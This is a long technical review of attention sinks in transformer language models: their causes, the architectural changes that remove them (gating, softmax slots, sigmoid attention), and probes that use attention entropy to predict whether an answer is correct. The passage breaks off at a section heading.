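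*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that massive activations come first. It found that sinks consistently appear in later layers than the massive activation, and it attributes the sinks to the first token's vector becoming nearly identical across texts, rather than to the softmax. Li found that the massive activation came two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama, and concludes that the causal relationship depends on the architecture.

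These findings are compatible because removing a massive activation from a trained model is different from training a model without one. Llama-3-8B learned its queries and keys with the massive activation present, so they no longer produce a sink when it is removed. A model trained with different normalisation can learn another way to give the first token a distinctive key. Massive activations appear to cause sinks in standard Llama models, but sinks can form without them.

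### Why it is usually the first token

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* starts with the averaging that attention performs. Averaging different vectors cancels out some of their differences, but the first token attends only to itself and so avoids this. If the value vectors are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, the variance of token $i$'s attention output is

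$$\sigma^2\sum_j A_{ij}^2 = \sigma^2 e^{-H_i^{(2)}}$$

where $H_i^{(2)}$ is the row's Rényi entropy. An even spread over 16 tokens reduces the variance to a sixteenth. The first row has zero entropy and keeps all of its variance. On this account, the broad attention of the earliest layers helps create the sink, because it makes every token except the first look more average. A few neurons in the next feed-forward network then respond strongly to the first token and write their output into a few coordinates.

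In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, blocking a token in the middle of the text from attending to any earlier token turned it into a new sink. Multiplying the difference between the token's attention output and the average output by a large factor had the same effect. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so a longer vector alone isn't enough to create a sink.

The word "variance" is slightly misleading here. The study measured variance across many random texts, but the BOS token is the usual sink even though its variance is zero, because it has the same vector in every text. Within a single text, the network can only respond to a vector's distance from the average, which the second intervention increased.

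The account also explains why the first token's sink rate fell to 0 in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B when Gu and colleagues gave them texts made of a single repeated token. Attention averages identical vectors in such a text, which leaves them unchanged, so every token has the same representation as the first. Because all the tokens develop massive activations, no single column dominates. GPT2-XL kept a sink rate of 62% because GPT-2 models add a learned position vector to each token, which makes the first token different from the rest.

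*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) identifies the circuit that uses this position vector. GPT-2 adds a fixed bias $b_Q$ to every query in a head, so each attention score includes the term $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$. Because this term is the same for every attending token, it raises or lowers a whole column of scores at once. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position vector into a massive activation in the coordinates that affect this term most.

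The researchers tested the circuit on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each. In layers 4 to 11, they measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of the input to the first token. If attention were spread evenly, this average would be 0.034.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 |
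| Swap the first two tokens' position signals after the first feed-forward network | 0.035 |
| Swap only the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The attention sink depends on the processed position signal and hardly at all on the word. Disabling the three massive coordinates in GPT-2 still leaves 65% of the attention in place, so they are only part of the cause there. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that other models have sinks without query biases or learned position vectors. Different architectures must therefore produce sinks through different circuits, so a single mechanical cause is unlikely.

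### What a model might gain from a sink

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Each attention step averages information across tokens, and after many steps their vectors can become too similar to distinguish. The researchers derive an upper bound on how much a change in token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$$

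The sum covers every route from $i$ to $j$ through the layers. $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar{\alpha}$ combines the attention weights for one step of the route with the residual connection. If a sink receives 90% of every token's attention, a step between two other tokens has about a tenth of the weight it would have without the sink, and a route with two such steps has about a hundredth. The other tokens therefore mix less when the sink's column sums are larger.

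Researchers tested this by changing a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect on every token's vector. The change spread much further when they removed BOS, and several heads' attention became visibly broader. But removing BOS can damage a model in other ways. In small models that the researchers trained with BOS always in first position, removing it reduced the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on BOS to a similar degree, some of the extra spread may occur because the model no longer works properly.

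The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models. Using a strict threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sink rates of 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues compared five model families at the usual threshold of 0.3 and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

The evidence on text length is also mixed. Over-mixing should be worse in longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in 120-million-parameter models trained on 128-token texts, but many in those trained on 2,048-token texts. Sun and colleagues found little difference in their 7-billion-parameter models, where the sink rate was 42% with a maximum length of 256 tokens and 46% with 1,024 or 4,096. Differences in model size and amount of training may explain some of the disagreement. However, when Sun and colleagues computed the loss only on positions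 from 2,048 to 4,096, the sink rate fell to 1.2%, even though models trained this way should need the most protection from over-mixing. They conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when predicting from nearby words.

Gu and colleagues make the more modest claim that the sink acts as a bias on the keys. The first token's vector never depends on other tokens, so its key can stay fixed and receive surplus attention without adding much to the output. The meaning of the text matters little. With random tokens as input, Llama-3-8B still had a sink rate of 91%, and Mistral-7B had 75%. Models learn the bias during training, and sinks disappeared when there was too little training data. In models trained to let the first few tokens attend to one another, the sink was spread among those tokens. This account doesn't explain why so many heads have surplus attention.

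Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, interpret sinks as reference points, like the origin on a map, that help the model position its other token vectors. They combine this with a claim about training, that the softmax favours concentrated, low-entropy attention. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to an attention score $s_{ij}$ shows how this could happen:

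$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\left(g_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\, g_{ik}\right), \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The update to a token's attention score is proportional to the weight the token already has. If two tokens are equally useful, one with a weight of 0.5 gets ten times the update of one with 0.05. Once a token has nearly all the weight, the gradients for the whole row approach zero, so concentrated attention tends to persist. This process lowers row entropy but doesn't make different rows concentrate on the same token. It could also produce an identity head, where each token attends to itself, so a sink also requires a target that all the rows share.

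Ruscio and colleagues suggest that rotary embeddings provide this target by leaving the first token's vector unrotated. That is probably not the explanation, because rotary scores depend only on the distance between two tokens, so an unrotated key has no built-in advantage. Sinks also form in models with ALiBi and in models with no explicit position encoding. The timing doesn't match well either. Ruscio and colleagues found that attention matrices stop resembling random noise within the first 8 training steps, but the sinks Gu and colleagues tracked took more than 1,000 steps to form. The early structure may help sinks form later.

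### Sinks that switch a head off and sinks that broadcast

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention to the sink can affect a head's output, though most of these accounts assume it does almost nothing. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to a token that attends to it. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. The two kinds of sink can have identical row entropies and column sums.

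If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on a sink and its output is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's value vector must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, the sink's value can't be longer than 0.22. A strong sink with a long value vector therefore can't be a no-op.

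The researchers trained small models on two artificial tasks with 32 tokens to check what each type of sink does. In the no-op task, attention had to leave some tokens unchanged and update the rest. The tokens that needed no update gave 99% of their attention to the sink, and the others gave it 1%. The sink's value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary one. In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find one source token and add a transformed copy of it to every token.

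The researchers then replaced the sink's value vector without changing any attention weights. In a separate test, they rerouted the attention by setting the sink's column to zero and rescaling the remaining weights in each row. The table gives the mean squared error after each change. The broadcast results are from the second layer.

| Intervention | No-op task | Broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
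| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Insert the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Insert an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.500 | 2.01 |
| Reroute attention to other tokens | 0.144 | 2.27 |

Setting the sink's value vector to zero separates the two types most clearly, since it has no effect on the no-op sink but ruins the broadcast. In the broadcast task, replacing the sink's value vector with one from another input made the model produce the answer for that other input. The error relative to that answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23, so the value vector was carrying the broadcast information.

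Both no-op and broadcast sinks also occur in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Sinks in its early and middle layers mostly have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Many sinks in the deeper layers have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every patch. In pretrained vision transformers, setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed little, but inserting an ordinary value or rerouting the attention disrupted the model. Broadcast sinks were sensitive to both zeroing and rerouting.

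Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. These sinks therefore seem to add mostly the same vector whatever the image shows, which makes them more like a learned bias than a summary of the image.

The tests cover only artificial tasks and vision transformers. In language models, the first token has short value vectors, which suggests that attending to it is a no-op, but sinks on other tokens may work differently.

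## What happens when the architecture removes the sink?

Several designs give a head another way to contribute little to a token, so the head no longer needs a sink. The first token then usually receives far less attention, and the model predicts text about as well as before. Row entropy doesn't always rise, because it also depends on how widely the head spreads the rest of its attention.

### What should happen to row entropy

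Suppose a head gives 90% of a token's attention to BOS, whose value vector is zero, and divides the other 10% evenly among three tokens. Its output is a tenth of the average of their value vectors. A head that can scale down its output could produce the same result by giving each of the three tokens a third of the attention and multiplying the output by 0.1. Row entropy would rise from 0.43 to 1.10 nats. If the 10% went to a single token instead, removing BOS's share in the same way would lower row entropy from 0.33 nats to zero.

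The earlier identity for a single row gives the general condition. With a weight of $s$ on the sink, the row's entropy is $H_b(s) + (1-s)H(\pi)$. Without the sink it is $H(\pi)$, which is higher only if

$$H(\pi) > \frac{H_b(s)}{s}$$

When $s = 0.5$, removing the sink raises entropy only if the remaining attention is spread over the equivalent of more than four tokens. When $s = 0.9$, the threshold is about 1.4 tokens. Removing a strong sink should therefore raise entropy in most heads, while removing a weak one can lower it. This assumes that $\pi$ stays the same, but a model trained without a sink may learn to spread its attention over the other tokens differently.

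### Attention without normalisation

Sigmoid attention replaces the softmax with a function that treats each token separately:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) v_j, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each weight lies between zero and one, and the weights in a row don't have to sum to one, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Gu and colleagues trained models with this and other kinds of attention. The table also includes a softmax with an extra slot, which the next part describes.

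| Attention | Parameters | First-token sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60 million | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, normalised | 60 million | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not normalised | 60 million | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Softmax with an extra slot | 60 million | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Softmax | 1 billion | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid, not normalised | 1 billion | 2.5% | 3.10 |

The sink depends on normalisation, since the sigmoid model that divides each row by its total had more sinks than the softmax model. The unnormalised sigmoid models had almost no sink, and they had no massive activations at either size. Models that allowed negative attention weights also had almost no sink, but they predicted text worse, with losses of 3.85 to 3.99.

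Because unnormalised rows don't sum to one, Gu and colleagues divided each row by its total before computing the sink rate. This discards how much the head attended overall. A head with weights of 0.9 and 0.9 and a head with weights of 0.01 and 0.01 both end up with 0.5 and 0.5, although the second head's output is only 1/90 as large. Row entropy computed this way would also be identical for the two heads.

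### An extra term in the softmax denominator

A second approach keeps the softmax but adds a slot that has no value vector:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_i} + \sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

In Gu and colleagues' version, the slot has a learned key $k^*$, so its score $b_i = q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_k}$ depends on the query. In GPT-OSS, $b$ is one learned number per head, the same for every query.

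With a learned key, the first-token sink and the massive activations disappeared. However, 73% of heads had a sink on the learned key's slot, four times the share that had one on the first token in the standard model. If the slot's column is left out of the measurement, attention looks much less concentrated, even though more heads send surplus attention to a sink than before.

Gu and colleagues also gave the slot a fixed value vector and increased that vector's length. At a length of 20, only 1.5% of heads still had a sink on the slot, while the first token's sink rate rose to 25.9%. Massive activations returned, and the loss barely changed. The model evidently learns to attend to a target that adds nothing to the output, and it turns the first token into one when the slot no longer works as one.

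Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a slot works like a gate. Let $L_i = \log\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}$. The total weight left for real tokens is then

$$1 - A_{i,\text{slot}} = \frac{e^{L_i}}{e^{L_i} + e^{b}} = \sigma(L_i - b)$$

The head's output is this number multiplied by the ordinary softmax output. Adding a slot therefore changes the entropy of the rescaled row only if the model learns different scores.

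The table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks for models of three sizes trained with standard attention, a GPT-OSS-style slot, or a gate on each head.

| Parameters | Standard | Slot | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54% | 40.31% | 40.43% |
| 1 billion | 42.59% | 43.27% | 42.69% |
| 2 billion | 45.46% | 46.35% | 46.30% |

Both alternatives beat standard attention at every size, but by less than one point. At 1 billion parameters, the result depends on one benchmark, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The standard model scored 47% on it, worse than guessing, while the slot model scored 58%. On the other nine benchmarks, the standard model had the highest average of the three.

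### Why GPT-OSS still attends to BOS

The BOS sinks that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in GPT-OSS are clearest in the middle layers. They hypothesize that heads still use BOS to supply a fixed bias, which a slot without a value vector can't do.

Gu and colleagues' results count against the idea that models need BOS to supply a bias. Slots with a learned value vector and slots without one both reduced the first token's sink rate to almost zero. If models needed the bias, the slots without a value vector should have left some of the sink in place. The models tested had only 60 million parameters, though, so a larger model might still use BOS in this way.

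Another possible reason is that the GPT-OSS slot has the same score $b$ for every query. If no token is relevant to a head and it scores all $n$ tokens at zero, the slot's share of attention is $e^b/(n + e^b)$. With $b = 5$, the slot receives 60% of the attention in a 100-token text but only 1.5% in a 10,000-token text. The head can keep the slot's share high only by giving every real token a lower score. A query can raise the score of BOS directly, so BOS may remain the easier sink in long texts. Training models that differ only in the type of slot would test both explanations.

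Like GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 is an exception. Fu and colleagues report that its first token can also receive substantial attention despite a learned slot. They recommend counting every token with a high attention weight and a short value vector as part of the sink.

### A gate on the attention output

Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and scales what the head produces:

$$\tilde{y}_i = G_i \odot y_i, \qquad G_i = \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

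Here $y_i$ is the head's ordinary output for token $i$, $x_i$ is the token's vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to. During training, the gate removes the pressure to create a sink, although it doesn't alter the attention weights directly.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design for large language models. Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 variants, using models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. Rizwan and colleagues collect the results for the larger model:

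| 15-billion-parameter model | Attention to the first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 |

The gate on the value vectors separates the two effects most clearly, since it cuts the largest activation by 88% but leaves most of the sink. One likely reason the sink remains is that this gate depends on the attended token, so it can't turn off a head's output for one query and not for another. A sink can, because the amount of attention it receives varies by query.

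Qiu and colleagues found that gating helped only slightly on texts up to 32,000 tokens, the length used in training. But after they extended the models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length on RULER, a long-context benchmark, while the ungated model scored 31.7. Fu and colleagues suggest that a first-token sink forces queries to cluster around one key, which makes it harder to distinguish among the other tokens. But gating also changes what a head can compute, so the gain may not come from removing the sink.

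### Following a column into the head's output

Kim and colleagues (November 2026) examined what happens to a dominant column after the head combines the value vectors. They used the covariance of the output $Y = AV$ across tokens, which measures how similar different tokens' outputs are. If the value vectors behave like independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}YY^\top\right] = \sigma^2 AA^\top = \sigma^2\sum_j a_j a_j^\top$$

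where $d$ is the length of a value vector and $a_j$ is column $j$ of the attention matrix. Each column adds one pattern across tokens. A strong sink adds the same value vector to nearly every token, so its pattern can dominate the covariance.

The gate weakens this pattern without having to remove the column. If 100 queries each give the sink a weight of 0.8, its column sum is 80. If the gate then multiplies every output by 0.1, the sink contributes as much as an ungated column with a sum of 8. The gradients to the sink's value vector shrink in the same way, which may explain why massive activations are smaller in gated models.

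In a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gate reduced nearly all patterns to less than 5% of their original energy, whether or not they matched a sink column. A difference appeared only after Kim and colleagues rescaled each output coordinate to the same variance. The patterns most like sink columns then kept 74% of their strength, and the least similar kept 94.5%. When the researchers replaced each token's gate values with their average, these figures rose to 95.7% and 99.0%. The gate therefore acts against sink patterns mainly by scaling some coordinates more than others.

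Kim and colleagues also trained matched models with Pythia-410M's architecture. Gating lowered the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 320 to 67. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 29.5 to 28.0, and average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 45.0% to 46.1%. In models with 2.8 billion parameters, the first token's sink score fell from 0.147 to 0.011.

The next table compares the first token's sink score in the smaller models with the score that uniform attention would give under the causal mask. The researchers trained a separate pair of models for the longest texts.

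| Text length | No gate | Gate | Perfectly even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| About 4,000 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| About 8,000 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a gate, the first token receives on average no more attention than the mask alone would give it. The columns still differ widely. At 4,000 tokens, the largest columns in the gated model have an average score of 0.003, about 12 times the mean for all columns. In the ungated model, the largest columns average roughly 290 times the mean.

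Some sinks also remain in weaker form. The researchers trained models with end-of-text markers, then inserted a marker halfway through a test text. The marker was the strongest sink in 89% of cases with a gate and 91% without, but its share of attention was only 0.055 with the gate, compared with 0.199 without.

These scores put almost no limit on row entropy. For 512 tokens, the earlier bound caps mean row entropy at 6.00 nats when the first token's score is 0.084 and at 6.22 nats when it is 0.013. Neither cap has any effect, because a causal head's mean row entropy can't exceed 5.25 nats, which it reaches when attention is perfectly even. Row entropy could therefore rise, fall or stay the same while the average first-token score fell this much.

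### When column sums and row entropy both fall

Rizwan and colleagues (September 2026) measured first-token attention, row entropy, massive activations and recall separately. Their title mentions million-token contexts, but the experiments use models with about 1 million parameters, trained on contexts of 96 tokens and tested on up to 768. They have planned a million-token test of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and set its pass marks, but have not yet run it.

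In the small-scale test, a model had to find a value planted in filler text. Returning any value that appeared in the text would score 25%.

| Model | Text length | Attention to first token | Row entropy (nats) | Largest activation | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96 | 31.6% | 1.63 | 74.9 | 32.0% |
| Softmax with gate | 96 | 26.1% | 1.40 | 36.2 | 28.1% |
| Softmax | 768 | 12.6% | 3.76 | 73.4 | 26.3% |
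| Softmax with gate | 768 | 10.3% | 3.39 | 34.0 | 31.8% |

The gated model gives less attention to the first token and has lower row entropy at these two lengths and the two in between. As a rough check, we can treat the 96-token averages as a single row. If attention to the other tokens had kept the same spread, the weaker sink would have raised entropy from 1.63 to 1.66 nats. The measured 1.40 nats implies that attention to the other tokens narrowed, from the equivalent of about 4.4 tokens to 3.1.

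This is weak evidence about gating, because the change in first-token attention is well within the variation between runs. In three runs, the ungated model put 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5% of its attention on the first token. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. After only 1,500 training steps, the small model hadn't learned to switch its heads off. The largest activation still halved, so it can fall without a clear change in the sink.

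The measures also differ in how they change with text length. In the ungated model, the first token's share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768. Rizwan and colleagues compare these figures with an equal share of $1/n$ and conclude that the preference for the first token grew from 30 to 97 times that share. Their comparison does not account for the causal mask's effect on the first column. With the mask included, the preference still grew, from about 7 to 16 times an equal share.

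### Low column concentration and use of context

Low column concentration in a gated model doesn't show that its heads are using the text. Two heads can have the same attention matrix, and therefore the same row entropy and column sums, but if one has a gate of 0.9 and the other a gate of 0.05, the second passes on almost nothing. Multiplying each row by its gate before summing the columns would reveal the difference, although a gate with a separate value for each coordinate has to be averaged first.

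Idle heads are common in all three designs. Fu and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B (standard attention), GPT-OSS-20B (a slot) and Qwen3-Next-80B (a gate). In each model, some heads were consistently active while many others contributed little. A slot or gate changes how a head stays idle, but it doesn't necessarily change how often the head is idle.

In hybrid models, sink scores can cover only some of the layers. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which summarises earlier text in a fixed-size state and produces no softmax attention matrix, so a sink score can cover only the other 24. Low sink scores in those softmax layers can also accompany poor recall. Rizwan and colleagues' small hybrid model gave the first token only 18.3% of the attention in its two softmax layers, and its row entropy of 2.25 nats was higher than the ungated model's. Its recall was 6%, below the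 8.3% expected from random guessing. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this to their simplified linear layers, so the result doesn't predict how Kimi K3 will perform, but it does show that a model can have weak sinks and broad attention with recall no better than chance.

The sink can also disappear without any change in architecture. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer instead of every token, first-token attention fell from 31.6% to 4.9%. Recall was 33.3%, almost the same as before.

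They also argue that the gated model reads long texts less evenly despite its weaker sink, but their figures are hard to reconcile. In the paper's text, the gated model's recall rises from about 22% for answers in the first tenth of the context to 50% for those in the last tenth. In their table, its recall is 36% for both the first quarter and the last, which would make it more even than the ungated model, whose recall rises from 21% to 36%.

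## Do wrong answers show in how widely each token attends?

Row entropy carries some information about whether an answer is correct. Detectors that combine the entropies of hundreds of heads often separate right from wrong answers well on short factual questions. But wrong answers come with broader attention in some models and heads, narrower attention in others, and sometimes no change in the average.

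Most of these studies score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Head Entropy

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, describe a detector called Head Entropy. They let a model answer a question with almost no randomness, compute the order-2 Rényi entropy of each row, as defined earlier, and average it for each head over one part of the text, such as the question or the answer. The result is one number $\bar H_k$ for each head $k$, from 448 numbers for Qwen3-1.7B to 4,096 for Qwen3-32B. A logistic regression turns them into a probability that the answer is correct:

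$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k \beta_k \bar H_k\Big)$$

The regression learns the coefficients $\beta_k$ from answers marked right or wrong. A penalty on their absolute values sets many of them to zero, so the prediction uses only some of the heads. Shuffling the attention weights within a row doesn't change the row's entropy, so the detector has no direct information about which tokens receive attention.

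The researchers tested three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on three question sets. TriviaQA has trivia questions without source text, HotpotQA supplies passages, and MedMCQA has multiple-choice medical questions. In the main labels, an answer is correct if it matches the reference exactly, so "wrong" covers every kind of error, not only hallucinations in the narrower sense. The models answered 17% to 69% of the questions correctly.

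When trained on one question set and tested on another, Head Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.76. The best competing method, Lookback Lens, which uses the share of attention that goes to the supplied context instead of newly written text, scored 0.70. The paper's +8.5% is a relative gain, equal to about 6 points of AUROC. Using only entropies from the question, before the model had written anything, Head Entropy scored 0.74 and the closest baseline scored 0.63, a relative gain of 17.7%.

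The question-only result can't depend on how the model wrote its answer. It probably reflects how difficult or unfamiliar the question is, or its topic. If a model often answers sports questions wrongly and those questions produce distinctive entropies, a probe can predict errors without detecting anything about a particular answer.

### The argument from the softmax

Ostmeier and colleagues support the method with an argument about training, which has four steps:

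1. Training changes a row's weights through the softmax's Jacobian, $J = \mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^\top$, where $a$ is the row.
2. Broad rows have a larger Jacobian, so a small change in the scores moves their weights more.
3. Training therefore tends to disrupt broad patterns and leave narrow ones in place.
4. Broad attention at answering time suggests a situation the model did not learn well, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

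The first version of the paper measures the Jacobian's size by its Frobenius norm and incorrectly states that this norm rises with Rényi entropy. When attention is spread evenly over $n$ tokens, the norm is $\sqrt{n-1}/n$, which peaks at two tokens and then falls. The trace introduced earlier, $1 - \sum_j a_j^2$, keeps rising as $n$ grows.

| Even spread over | 1 token | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
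|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trace | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The revised paper, *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, uses the trace, which fixes step 2. Steps 3 and 4 remain hypotheses. How far training moves a row also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, and Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure it. If all the tokens in a row are equally useful, that gradient is zero no matter how broad the row is. A stable pattern can also lead to a false answer, since a model can learn a common misconception as firmly as a fact.

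As evidence for step 3, the researchers show that average head entropy fell over the training of OLMo-2-1B. A growing attention sink would produce the same fall, and Papamichalis and Ruane found that this was the main cause in the larger Pythia models. A fall during training also doesn't show whether right and wrong answers differ in entropy after training.

### Testing the direction without a trained probe

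The revised paper tests whether broad attention means error by averaging the trace over all heads, with no training, and counting a higher value as a sign of a wrong answer. A trained regression can't test this because it can give each head a positive or negative coefficient. The comparison replaces Llama-3.2-3B with Gemma-4-12B and adds two datasets: FEVER, where the model judges claims, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The untrained average scored 0.736 overall.

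The table compares it with probes trained and tested on the same question set.

| Model | Trained, TriviaQA | Trained, HotpotQA | Trained, MedMCQA | Untrained, mean of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.874 | 0.891 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.892 | 0.848 | 0.911 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.877 | – | 0.860 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.739 | 0.536 |

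The results for the Qwen3 models fit the predicted direction well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained average performs close to chance, although trained probes on the same model do much better. The entropies therefore contain information about errors, but averaging all heads with equal weight and the same sign loses most of it. Either wrong answers come with higher entropy in some informative heads and lower entropy in others, or uninformative heads greatly outnumber the informative ones.

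Training a probe also helps little when the test questions come from a different dataset. The trained probe beat the untrained average by 0.001 in that case, compared with 0.141 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. The coefficients learned for each head seem to capture mostly features of a particular question set.

Text length may explain part of the untrained result. The formula doesn't divide by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens, and the Qwen3 models write a few hundred tokens of reasoning before they answer. If they reason for longer on questions they get wrong, their answer tokens can attend to more text and may have higher entropy just from that. The untrained average did best on MATH (0.88) and MedMCQA (0.81), where difficult questions plausibly lead to long reasoning, and scored between 0.63 and 0.69 on the other three datasets. Comparing right and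 wrong answers with equally long reasoning would show how much length matters.

### Divergence from uniform attention

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, published in May, measures how far each row is from an even spread. With $n$ visible tokens, an even spread gives each a weight of $1/n$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is

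$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\log\frac{a_j}{1/n} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\log a_j + \log n\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j = \log n - H$$

The last step holds because the weights sum to one. High divergence means low entropy, and so narrow attention. In the first worked example, the fourth token's row had an entropy of 1.75 bits, so its divergence is $\log_2 4 - 1.75 = 0.25$ bits.

When all rows have the same number of visible tokens, divergence and entropy give a linear probe the same information. They give different information when lengths vary. A head that gives BOS all its attention has zero entropy at every length, but its divergence is 4.6 nats at 100 tokens and 6.9 at 1,000, so the divergence depends only on the length of the text. Dividing the divergence by $\log n$ removes this problem and gives one minus the normalized entropy.

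van Dijk averages the divergence over the generated tokens in each head and trains a sparse logistic regression on the results, much as Head Entropy does. The labels come from matching answers against references. For TruthfulQA the model had to choose a letter, and for GSM8K only the final number counted.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
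| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

To check for simpler explanations, van Dijk tested whether length alone predicts correct answers for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA. Answer length scored 0.36 and prompt length 0.44, which van Dijk treats as close to chance or weakly reversed. But a regression can flip a predictor's sign, which would turn a score of 0.36 into 0.64. Length could therefore contribute to the result, although length alone scores well below the full probe.

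In a separate test on the same model and dataset, divergence scored 0.77 over the prompt alone, 0.87 over the answer alone, and 0.82 over both together. As with Head Entropy, part of the signal is present before the model starts to answer.

The gap in average divergence between right and wrong answers was largest in the middle layers. Of the heads the regression selected, 54% were in the middle third of Llama-3.2-3B and 46% in the middle third of Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B, the middle and last thirds tied at 36%. But the probe doesn't depend on any one region. Removing the middle layers lowered its TriviaQA score only from 0.858 to 0.844, and removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients raised it to 0.872. Many heads evidently contain overlapping information. No head was selected for all four datasets.

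**Types of word.** Named entities had higher average divergence than other content words, while stop words and punctuation had lower divergence. Named entities also made up 73% of the words in the top 1% by divergence, and van Dijk concludes that the signal is concentrated on factual tokens. The evidence for this is thin. Named entities were 67% of all the words in the analysis (961 of 1,445), so chance alone would put about 10 of them among the roughly 15 words in the top 1%, and the actual number was 11. These figures also compare types of word, not right and wrong answers.

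Wrong answers were more likely to contain rows with very high divergence, which runs counter to the paper's starting idea that an uncertain model attends diffusely. One explanation is that the model focused on a misleading token. Another is that wrong answers tended to be longer, at least on TriviaQA, and longer answers have more chances to contain such a row. Using the maximum instead of the mean lowered the probe's score from 0.858 to 0.795, so the extremes were not the most useful part of the signal.

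### Four models with two different patterns

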